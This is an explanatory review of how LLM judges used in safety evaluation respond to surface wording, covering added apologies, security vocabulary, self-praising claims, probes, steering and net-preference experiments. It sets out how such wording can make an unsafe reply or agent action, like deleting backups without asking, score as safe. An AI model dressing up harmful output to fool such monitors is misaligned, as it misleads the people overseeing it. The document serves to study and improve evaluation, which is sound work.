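# Surface-cue sensitivity in LLM judges: safety wording, security vocabulary and the behaviour a judge is meant to assess

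## What a prompted judge does, and what counts as a surface cue

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. A researcher sends a model an instruction, such as "say which of these two replies is safer", followed by the replies, and takes the model's answer as the verdict. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, and a model used this way is called a judge. Human graders are slow and expensive, so safety testers increasingly use judges to decide whether a chatbot refused a dangerous request, or whether an agent (an LLM that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a database) exceeded its permissions.

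Surface-cue sensitivity is a fault in which such a judge responds more to the words in a text than to the behaviour the text describes. Safe text tends to contain particular words. Chatbots apologise when they refuse, cautious replies carry disclaimers, and careful engineers write "encrypted" or "least privilege" (the rule that a program gets only the permissions it needs). A judge with this fault can score a dangerous act as safe because of how the text describes it. How often this happens varies a good deal between judge models.

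### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the item to assess, C is the context (the prompt template and any earlier dialogue), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model and E is the evaluation that it generates. The criterion, meaning the instruction that sets what the judge should assess, is part of C. So the criterion and the item reach the model as one stretch of text. Any word in that text can affect the output, whether or not the criterion makes the word relevant.

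Safety judges often need the original request as well as the reply, because a list of chemicals can be harmless in answer to a question about cleaning but dangerous in answer to one about poison. The judge in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, receives both the instruction and the reply and returns "refusal" or "fulfillment". Judges of agents need a longer input. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prints a full prompt containing the user's request, the surrounding context with notes on how far to trust each part, and the complete record of what the agent did. Before giving a single score, the judge separately assesses authorisation (whether the agent stayed within what the user permitted) and intrinsic safety (whether it did something unsafe, even at the user's explicit request).

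A judge can output a score, say from 1 to 10, or a label. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether chatbots refuse harmless questions. Its labelling prompt, which *STAR-1* (2025) reprints, lets the judge choose full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusal covers replies that refuse and then answer anyway, such as one that calls "killing time at the airport" unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there.

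Scores and labels of this sort come from single-item judging, where the model assesses one text at a time. In pairwise comparison, it receives two texts and picks one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare the two methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise judging becomes impractical as more systems are compared, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-item scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Many pairwise prompts also allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones. This distinction matters for safety because a text can be safer than another and still be unsafe.

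The judging format probably also affects how easily wording can change a verdict. When a judge labels a single item safe or unsafe, a cue changes the label only if it pushes the item across the cut-off. In a pairwise comparison of two equally safe texts, the judge has no difference in behaviour to go on, so even a slight effect of wording may be enough to decide the verdict.

### Why judges replaced string matching

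Before judges became common, researchers usually counted refusals with a list of phrases. The *XSTest* list includes "sorry", "i cannot", "it is not ethical" and "as an ai". A reply that opens with a listed phrase counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as compliance. With other lists, a match anywhere in the reply counts as a refusal.

This method counts a reply that apologises and then gives the dangerous instructions as a refusal, and it counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports the second problem. Its list did not cover all the ways its models declined, so its evaluation used GPT-4. Editing the list only partly helps. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) dropped "As an AI" because the phrase often appeared in helpful replies, but kept "illegal" and "unethical", which an ordinary answer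 about the law might contain.

Comparisons with human labels show how large the errors are. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 300 prompt-response pairs, 200 from jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training) and 100 from *XSTest*. String matching agreed with the expert majority on 56.0% of the pairs, and GPT-4 on 90.3%. Both missed 9.1% of the harmful responses, but string matching flagged as harmful 64.2% of the responses that the experts considered harmless, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) similarly reports false alarm rates of 53.2% for a keyword detector and 4.8% for GPT-4. *SORRY-Bench* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37.3 and GPT-4o scored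 78.9.

Sometimes the errors lean towards misses rather than false alarms. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a substring detector that labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and so missed most of the unsafe ones.

String matching is still used where volume matters more than accuracy. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a 30-phrase detector as its main measure on about 215,000 replies because the detector costs nothing and always gives the same answer. It also reports an LLM judge's results. Elsewhere, LLM judges have replaced string matching, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a judge can separate the decision to refuse from the wording of a refusal.

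*SORRY-Bench* classifies a reply by whether it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe instruction. A reply with such content counts as fulfilment even if it opens with "I'm sorry" or a warning about ethics, while one that opens with "Sure" and then provides nothing useful counts as refusal. A phrase list cannot apply this rule because it detects only phrases. An LLM judge could apply it, but agreement with human labels does not prove that it does. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that an added apology alone shifted the verdicts of most of the 11 judges they tested.

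### The biases of 2023

Researchers knew early on that judges respond to irrelevant features. Zheng and colleagues asked three judges to compare pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. Claude-v1 gave a consistent verdict in 23.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first, which is known as position bias. To test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer text, the same team took 23 answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list on top, which added no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

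These results are for models from 2023, and position bias has outlasted verbosity bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges in which verbosity bias stayed below 0.011 for every judge. Among the 2024-era safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, swapping the order of the answers changed one model's win rate by as much as 29%, while extra length changed no judge's by more than 2.5%. The usual remedy is still to run each comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the two verdicts agree, as Zheng and colleagues proposed.

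### Surface cue, flip and noise floor

Order and length are easy to classify as surface cues, since hardly anyone would call them part of safety. Wording is harder to classify, so the term needs a definition. Chen and colleagues write a judge as a function J(x, c) = y, which takes an item x and a criterion c to a verdict y, and they write y\*(x, c) for the correct verdict. The intended property is what the criterion is meant to pick out, in this case whether the behaviour in the text is safe. A surface cue is a feature of wording or form that can change while the intended property stays the same. Changing only a cue therefore leaves y\* unchanged, so any change in y is a mistake or noise.

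Whether a feature is a surface cue therefore depends on the criterion. A polite tone is a surface cue when the criterion is "prefer the safer behaviour", but it is what the judge should assess when the criterion is "prefer the more polite reply". Disclaimers are likewise irrelevant to whether a reply gives instructions for making a bomb, but central to whether it warns the reader. Chen and colleagues add that the size of an edit does not show whether the correct verdict has changed. Replacing "asked first" with "never asked" can reverse it, while a complete rewrite can leave it the same. Someone has to decide the correct verdict before the test begins, so Chen and colleagues use human annotators, because using a model would mean testing a model against itself.

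A flip is a change in the judge's verdict between two versions of the same item. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict flips, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which items were counted. In pairwise judging, the verdict can also be a tie. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts a change from "B" to "tie" as a flip, just like a change from "B" to "A", so its flip rate does not show how far verdicts moved.

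Some flips have nothing to do with the edit, because judges change their verdicts even on identical input. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, so researchers set it to 0 to reduce this variation, but some remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found rates between 0.13% and 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety judges had rates between 0 and 5.7%.

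An item's flip rate is the share of its pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if nine runs return "A" and one returns "B", 9 of the 45 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 20%. The average over items is the chance that two single runs of an item disagree, so it can be compared directly with the flip rate between two versions that the judge assessed once each. If rewording flips 6% of items and repetition alone flips 5%, the rewording has had very little effect. The share of items that ever changed in ten runs is not a suitable comparison, because it rises with the number of runs.

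Noise is also concentrated on certain items. Ayyagari's main judge had a flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that this happens because small computational differences between runs can change the verdict when the model rates the two options almost equally. A pairwise test of surface cues compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, so it consists largely of such near-ties. A noise floor estimated on a general benchmark could therefore be far too low, and the repeat runs should use the test's own items.

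### Four versions of one deletion

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to clear old records from a database. In the request, which the judge always receives, the company mentions that the agent has an authenticated session that afternoon (the system has checked who is logging in) and that the database is encrypted. The agent then does one of two things, and each action is described in two different ways.

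| Behaviour | Plain words | Security vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | In the afternoon session on the company database, the agent asked the owner which files to remove and deleted only the files she listed. | In the authenticated session on the encrypted database, the agent asked the owner which files to remove and deleted only the files she listed. |
| Unsafe | In the afternoon session on the company database, the agent deleted the backups without asking the owner. | In the authenticated session on the encrypted database, the agent deleted the backups without asking the owner. |

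A single-item judge with the criterion "is this behaviour safe?" should give the same verdict across each row (invariance) and different verdicts down each column (responsiveness). A pairwise judge faces six possible pairs. Two of them describe the same behaviour in different words, so the right answer is a tie. In the other four, the agent that asked the owner should win, whatever the wording. The most informative of these compares the safe behaviour in plain words with the unsafe behaviour in security vocabulary, because a bias towards that vocabulary favours the wrong answer.

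Some security words describe real protections, which a judge should take into account. If the unsafe version read "the agent encrypted the backup, then deleted the old copies", a judge that raised its score would be responding to a protective act, not just to wording. "Least privilege" has the same problem because it reports a real limit on what the agent could access. In the table, "authenticated" and "encrypted" only repeat facts from the request, and the plain versions repeat two other facts from it at about the same length. However, because the request contains the security words, the judge sees them once even in the plain versions, which may weaken any effect they have.

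A literature search found no experiment that adds security vocabulary to a record, leaves the behaviour in it unchanged, and gives it to a judge instructed to prefer safe behaviour. The existing evidence is indirect. Experiments with apologies and similar phrases use that criterion, but they test different words, mostly in chatbot replies. Studies of code, documents and agent records test wording closer to security vocabulary.

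Other studies concern the criterion. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that scraped a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms. A Claude Haiku judge called this unsafe when the policy used the words "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The record of the agent's behaviour was identical both times, so the case shows that the judge was sensitive to the wording of its instructions. It does not show how the same judge would respond to security words in the record. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges tend to keep the notion of safety they learned in training even when the prompt supplies a different policy, so the instruction "prefer the safer behaviour" may not fully determine what a judge measures.

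## How words associated with safety can enter a verdict

A word like "encrypted" could make a judge's verdict on a harmful act more favourable in at least four ways. The model may have learned that such words usually accompany safe text. It may match them to the word "safe" in its criterion. It may accept the text's claims about itself as true. Or the text may describe the behaviour so unclearly that its wording is the best evidence available. Several of these explanations can apply to the same judge, but they are worth separating because they lead to different predictions, and because relying on wording is not a mistake when the judge has no better evidence.

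### A correlation learned in training

A language model learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it further on preferences between replies. In both kinds of data, some words probably occur mostly in safe replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose several of their test phrases for this reason. Besides apologies, they tested citations, which are common in safe replies about misinformation, and offers to help with something else, which often follow a refusal. A model that picked up these patterns could score a reply well just because it contains an apology.

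High agreement with human labels does not show that a judge is assessing safety. Suppose, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do, that 80% of the safe replies in a labelled dataset contain an apology. A judge that only looks for apologies may then agree with most of the labels, as would a judge that assesses safety.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail when shown a cow on a beach.

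The best-known example with text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, a rule that usually works on the standard data. They built a test set, HANS, in which the words overlap but the second sentence often does not follow from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Models that scored well on the standard test got most of these cases wrong.

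Chen and colleagues place their work on judges in this tradition and show that shortcuts can reproduce many of the labels in the data people use to validate judges. A classifier that saw only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The designers of another dataset, RewardBench, tried to remove length as a clue by ensuring that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so choosing the shorter answer was correct on 59.7% of pairs.

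The comparison with HANS is limited because the models tested on it had trained on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, whereas a prompted judge receives its task as an instruction. Outsiders also rarely have access to a judge's training data, so they cannot count how often a word occurred in safe text.

If a learned correlation is responsible, a cue should make a reply look safer when it usually accompanies safe text and less safe when it usually accompanies unsafe text. Apologies fit this prediction, since most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested favoured them. Fake citations don't fit it, because they should have made replies look safer, but about half of the judges marked those replies down and none clearly favoured them.

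With security vocabulary, it is hard to predict which way the correlation would shift a verdict. "Encrypted" appears in descriptions of good engineering, but also in reports of ransomware, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. "Authenticated session" appears in accounts of attackers taking one over. A model that had learned only which words occur together could give a favourable or unfavourable verdict, depending on the rest of the text.

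### Overlap with the words of the criterion

A judge model reads the criterion and the item as one text, so it may respond to similarity between them. "Prefer the safer behaviour" is close in meaning to "secure", "protected" and "hardened", but not to "I'm sorry". Similarity might therefore explain an effect of security vocabulary, but it explains the effect of apologies poorly.

The nearest evidence comes from search, where researchers use LLMs to label whether a passage answers a query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that these judges seem to be influenced by the query's words appearing in the passage. The paper tested this by inserting the query, or its individual words, at random positions in random or irrelevant passages. A judge that assessed relevance should have rejected all of these passages.

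*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) separates words from meaning more carefully. It inserts three kinds of sentence into irrelevant passages: one that is relevant to the query but avoids its words, one that uses the query's words in a way unrelated to what the searcher wanted, and the query itself. A safety version of this design would compare a sentence that uses "safe" irrelevantly with one that describes a precaution in plain language. The inserted sentences would need to be the same length, because the study also found that judges tend to give shorter passages lower labels even when the meaning is the same.

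A passage that answers a query will normally contain some of the query's words, so those words are at least weak evidence of relevance, whereas an agent that behaves safely has no particular reason to mention safety.

The word "safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something does no harm, or that it is protected against attackers, which engineers usually call "secure". One agent might delete a company's backups over an encrypted connection while another reads a public weather page over an unencrypted one. Only the first agent does harm, but a judge that read "safer" as "more secure" would rank it as the safer of the two because its connection is encrypted.

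Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has fuzzy boundaries. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when it refers only to emotional harm, the word is still vague, because there will be borderline cases. They are concerned that an LLM often settles on one reading of such a term without disclosing the others.

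They leave aside cases where the context makes one meaning clearly correct, and judging agents may not be such a case. If an agent sends a password over an open connection, its behaviour is unsafe because it is insecure. A criterion for agents therefore often needs both meanings, and "prefer the safer behaviour" does not specify how to weigh them when they conflict.

A literature search found no experiment on whether judges confuse the two meanings. If they do, a criterion that avoids the word, such as "which agent did less damage?", should weaken the effect of security vocabulary. The effect might also be larger in German or Spanish, where a single noun (*Sicherheit*, *seguridad*) covers both safety and security. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports that judges keep the notion of safety they learned in training. If so, rewording the criterion may achieve little.

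### Claims that a text makes about itself

A judge may also treat a text's description of itself as evidence of its quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, gave seven judges answers to questions from nine benchmarks and asked for scores from 1 to 10. One of their edits only added a sentence to the answer, such as "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined". With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, this raised the mean score on all nine benchmarks, by between 0.41 and 1.15 points. The overall mean before the edit was 5.84.

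Some favourable claims did not raise scores, though. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the same judge's mean score on every benchmark, and attributing the answer to GPT-4 made almost no difference. Unfavourable claims had much larger effects. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the answer's score by 1.56 points on average.

This asymmetry held for all seven judges. Unfavourable cues lowered the mean score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points, even after Xu and colleagues left out the two kinds that tended to backfire. If safety judges behave similarly, "unencrypted" might lower a harmless act's score more than "encrypted" raises a harmful one's. That is a guess, because these judges scored the quality of answers, not the safety of behaviour.

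If safety words raise a judge's score because the judge trusts the text's claims, the effect should depend on what the words describe. "The agent handled the records securely" makes a claim about the act, while "The agent deleted the records of the Secure Systems team" only uses a similar word in a team's name. If the wording raises the score in both cases, the judge is responding to something other than the text's claims, such as a learned correlation or overlap with the wording of the criterion.

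An agent's claims can also be evidence rather than surface cues. The only sign of permission in a record may be the agent's own statement, "I asked the owner and she agreed". Whether this is true matters a great deal for safety, so the judge has to decide how far to believe it. "I worked carefully" is closer to a surface cue, because it would fit almost any behaviour.

### When the text leaves the behaviour unclear

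Some records leave out a fact the judge needs. For example, "The agent cleared the old records in the afternoon session" leaves open whether the agent asked anyone first. If careful agents tend to write in a certain style, then style is evidence about what the agent did in such cases, and a sensible judge should use it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 80% of safe texts and 10% of unsafe texts contain a certain cue. The ratio of these two figures is the cue's likelihood ratio, and it tells us how much the cue should change the odds that a text is safe:

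odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | safe) / P(cue | unsafe)

= 1 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

Safe and unsafe texts are equally common in this example, so the odds that a text is safe, before considering the cue, are 1. Odds of 8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Counting gives the same result. If 80 of 100 safe texts and 10 of 100 unsafe texts contain the cue, then 80 of the 90 texts with the cue are safe.

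Of the texts without the cue, 20 are safe and 90 are unsafe, so the probability of safety drops to 2/11, or about 18%. These probabilities also depend on how common safe texts are overall. If only one text in ten is safe, a text with the cue is safe with probability 8/17, or about 47%.

Now suppose that the text says that the agent deleted the backups without asking the owner, and that this settles the matter under the criterion. Every text that reports this deletion describes an unsafe act, whether or not it contains the cue. The odds of safety are therefore zero before the judge considers the cue, and multiplying zero by 8 still gives zero. In general, once the stated behaviour determines whether an act is safe,

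P(safe | behaviour, cue) = P(safe | behaviour)

The cue was useful only because it helped the judge infer the behaviour, so it is unnecessary when the text states the behaviour.

The stated facts may almost settle whether the act was safe. Suppose they leave odds of 1 to 99 that it was. A judge that still multiplies these odds by 8 gets 8 to 99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 7.5%. This is an error, because the ratio of 8 describes texts in general, and the judge needs the ratio among texts that report these facts, which is probably much closer to 1.

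An increase this small matters mainly in pairwise comparisons of similar texts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology had a larger effect when the two replies were otherwise identical than when they came from different models. With the otherwise identical replies, the judge could read both in full and the right answer was a tie, so its errors were not due to missing evidence.

If judges use wording only to fill gaps in a record, its effect should shrink as records become more explicit, and disappear once they contain everything that matters. An effect that remains in fully explicit records needs another explanation. Even a judge that uses a cue sensibly relies on a stable ratio between the cue's frequency in safe texts and its frequency in unsafe ones. Suppose 80% of safe texts contain the cue. If people who write unsafe texts learn which words favour a safe verdict and include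 the cue just as often, the ratio falls to 1 and the cue no longer helps distinguish the two.

### Inside the judge

Researchers can examine what an open-weight model computes before it gives a verdict, because its developers publish the trained network. As the model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues gave three open-weight judges the same answers with and without a cue, and recorded the activations just before each judge produced its score.

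The judge's activations differed systematically between answers with a cue and the originals, and different kinds of cue were easier to tell apart in the later layers. A simple classifier using these activations could separate answers with unfavourable cues from the originals with an AUC of about 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen. Many cues therefore changed the activations without affecting the score.

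Any change to a text changes the activations, so these differences alone do not show what produces a biased score. Xu and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations directly, a technique known as steering:

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction that separates answers with the cue from answers without it, and α sets how far to move h along v. Adding v while the judge read an unedited answer lowered its score, as the cue would have done. Subtracting v while the judge read an edited answer brought the score back close to the original. Moving h equally far in a random direction had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had an intermediate effect, which suggests that different cues affect the score partly through the same mechanism.

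This result has limits. Xu and colleagues estimated each direction from answers whose scores had changed markedly. Their main steering experiments used three unfavourable cues and did not test the claim of careful revision. They conclude only that pushing along the direction is enough to change a score, so a cue in the text might normally affect the score in some other way.

Other work on judges supports this caution. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covers 41 judges, editing the activations could change the verdict at earlier layers than those where the verdict first became readable. The median depth at which edits first changed the verdict was 58% of the way through the network. A classifier that reads the verdict from a late layer may therefore be reading a decision that earlier layers have already made. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicts from activations whether swapping the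 order of two answers will change a verdict, and likewise does not claim that the predictive signal causes the change.

### Do models represent safety or its vocabulary?

If a model's activations represented only the vocabulary of safety, no instruction could make the model judge anything else. Researchers investigate whether activations represent more than vocabulary by using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. They then compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, often just its word counts.

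Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but simple word counts did nearly as well. The team then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the team paraphrased the requests to remove phrasing typical of harmful ones, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in *XSTest* that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "kill a Python process".

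Two other studies also found probes that respond to particular words. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a few early-layer features that respond to derogatory words largely account for the confidence of a toxicity probe. This is not very surprising, since much toxic text is toxic because of its words. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) lists the words that most strongly activate its harm probes. Many are obviously connected to harm, but others, such as "say", "top" and "stopped", are innocuous.

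Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, studied how well the evidence supports a medical claim, a property that, like safety, tends to be accompanied by certain vocabulary. Probes recovered this property from the activations of all 22 models, but word statistics did better, and adding the activations to the word statistics did not improve the result for any model. The probes did no better than chance at predicting grades from a grading system they had not seen in training.

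Two studies had more positive results, with probes doing better than the text-only classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmfulness probes on *XSTest* and on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts as well as harmless ones that sound harmful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a request calls for, on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording.

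| Study | What the probe predicts | Probe | Text-only classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tayebi Arasteh | Strength of clinical evidence | AUC 0.72 (median) | AUC 0.79 |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, on *XSTest* | Harmfulness of a request | AUC 0.88 to 0.93 | AUC 0.73 |
| The same probes, on OR-Bench | Harmfulness of a request | AUC 0.67 to 0.84 | AUC 0.64 |
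| *Structured but Silent* | Capabilities a request calls for | 79% accuracy | 62% accuracy |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. In *XSTest*, alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, so a classifier cannot separate them well by vocabulary alone. In the medical claims, vocabulary was nearly enough to predict the grade, so a probe had little room to improve on it. Even the more successful harmfulness probes lost much of their advantage on OR-Bench, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

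A probe is also a separate classifier, so it can make mistakes the model does not. Wang and colleagues report that the same models classified requests well when simply asked to. A probe that relies on trigger words therefore does not show that a judge built on the same model relies on them.

The opposite inference also fails, because a model may represent a property without using it. Tayebi Arasteh's probes recovered the evidence grades from the models' activations, but the same models did no better than chance when asked to grade the evidence themselves. Steering along the direction for evidence strength changed the models' expressed certainty no more than steering in a random direction did. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about judges, which often don't react when an edit makes a claim more confident, although other research has found that models' activations represent expressed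 confidence.

To show that a cue normally acts through a particular part of the network, researchers would have to run the judge on the text with the cue, replace the activations in that part with those from the plain version, and check whether the verdict reverts. Even a clear result would not show why the judge works this way, since a learned correlation and trust in the text's claims could both act through the same activations. The most direct test of a learned correlation would be to train copies of a model on data in which the cue is equally common in safe and unsafe text. The other explanations are easier to test, because researchers can reword the criterion, move the words to where they make no claim about the act, or state the behaviour in full, all without access to the judge's activations.

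## Experiments that add safety wording to unchanged replies

The simplest test for a surface cue is to add a sentence to a reply, leave the rest alone, and see whether the verdict changes. Two teams have run this test on safety judges, with very different results. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the reply with an added apology almost every time. In the other, adding a refusal changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. The experiments used different judge models, tasks, added text and instructions, so the results may not conflict.

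### An apology on one of two identical replies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant started with 576 prompts written by safety specialists. They collected replies from five chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and arranged them in 2,303 pairs. Trained annotators marked the safer reply in each pair. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest concern sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation or self-harm. The 11 judges are models from around 2024 and include at least one larger and one smaller model from each of five developers.

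The judges had to pick the safer of two replies, or answer "Tie" if both were equally safe, without giving reasons. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the second reply only reworded the first and the correct answer was a tie, so the judges had seen that wording alone should not decide the verdict.

For the tie-detection test, the team paired each reply with an edited copy of itself. One edit added an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologises and says it cannot respond, although the full answer follows. Others credited the answer to a fake source, added a closing offer of further help, or reworded the answer at greater length. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant regard all these edits as irrelevant to safety, so the correct verdict is always a tie.

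Each judge's score is its net preference, which is the percentage of verdicts for the edited copy minus the percentage for the original, averaged over both orders of presentation. A score of +100 means the judge always chose the edited copy, and a score of 0 means it either always declared a tie or made errors that cancelled out.

| Judge | Apology: net preference, identical replies | Apology: change in win rate, different replies | Fake source: net preference, identical replies | Longer wording: net preference, identical replies | Agreement with annotators |
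| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −10 | −25 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −4 | −14 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +76 | +12 | −7 | −9 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −16 | −12 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | −19 | +8 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +2 | +1 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −4 | −5 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −9 | −22 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −3 | −5 | 68% |
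| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | +8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy by at least 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo's score of +97 means that it chose that copy in at least 97% of comparisons. Mid-range scores are more ambiguous. Claude 3 Sonnet's +46 could mean that it chose the apologetic copy 46% of the time and otherwise declared a tie, or that it chose the apologetic copy 73% of the time and the plain one 27%.

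The two exceptions come from the same developer, Cohere, where both researchers work. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while its smaller relative, Command R, marked apologetic replies down heavily. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not explain this difference. The two results show that language models do not inevitably favour apologetic replies, and that the direction of a bias has to be measured for each judge.

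The other edits had weaker effects. Most judges marked longer wording down slightly, the opposite of the verbosity bias researchers found in 2023. The closing offer of help shifted net preference by −17 to +10 points.

Adding references can also lower scores outside safety evaluation. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) added references to answers that GPT-4o-mini was grading for general quality. The score fell by almost half, whether the references were genuine but only loosely relevant or tailored to the question. In its explanations, the judge often called the citations unnecessary. Safety judges might mark down fake sources for the same reason, but the judges in the apology experiment gave no explanations that could confirm this.

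The team edited every reply in the tie-detection test, including the safe ones, and the published scores do not separate pairs of safe replies from pairs of harmful ones. This limits the test, because a preference between two equally harmless replies does little damage in practice.

### Replies from two different models

Testers usually want to know which of two chatbots is safer rather than how a reply compares with a copy of itself, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a second test on the original pairs. They counted how often the first chatbot's replies beat the second's, added the same edit to all of the first chatbot's replies, and counted again. They then did the same for the other chatbot and averaged the two changes.

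The effect of an apology was much smaller here. GPT-4 Turbo shifted by 15 percentage points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 65%. Mistral Large, which had favoured apologies by 39 points when comparing otherwise identical replies, shifted by 1 point. Nine judges still shifted by more than 2 points. A fake source lowered a chatbot's win rate by up to 8 points, while the closing offer of help and longer wording made almost no difference. For seven of the 11 judges, swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect than the apology.

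The shift was probably smaller because real pairs often differ in safety and the judges responded to the difference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that judges often rely more on statistical correlations than on a concept of safety. But the smaller shift counts against the strongest reading of the first test, that judges have learned only to look for apologies, because such judges should have responded strongly to them in both tests. Some replies in the real pairs probably already contained an apology, which would also weaken the effect of adding another.

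A shift of 10 or 15 points still matters, because two chatbots on a safety leaderboard can differ by less than that. A chatbot that apologises more often could therefore rank higher without being any safer.

Larger judges were usually, but not always, less affected by an apology. In four of the five families, the smaller model shifted more (for example, 12 points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Llama 3 70B), but in the GPT-4 family the smallest model shifted least.

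### Agreement with people, and panels of judges

Agreement with human labels, which developers usually use to choose a judge, was a poor guide to robustness in this experiment. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often (71%) but had a net preference for apologies of +66. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement (62%) and was the least affected by apologies.

All 11 agreement figures are low compared with other work on judges, but the judges' errors may not be the only cause. When two replies were equally safe, the annotators had to pick the higher-quality one and choose a tie only if the replies were very similar, while the judges had to declare a tie. The annotators also had training and a detailed rubric that the judges were not given. A judge could therefore follow its prompt exactly and still disagree with the human label.

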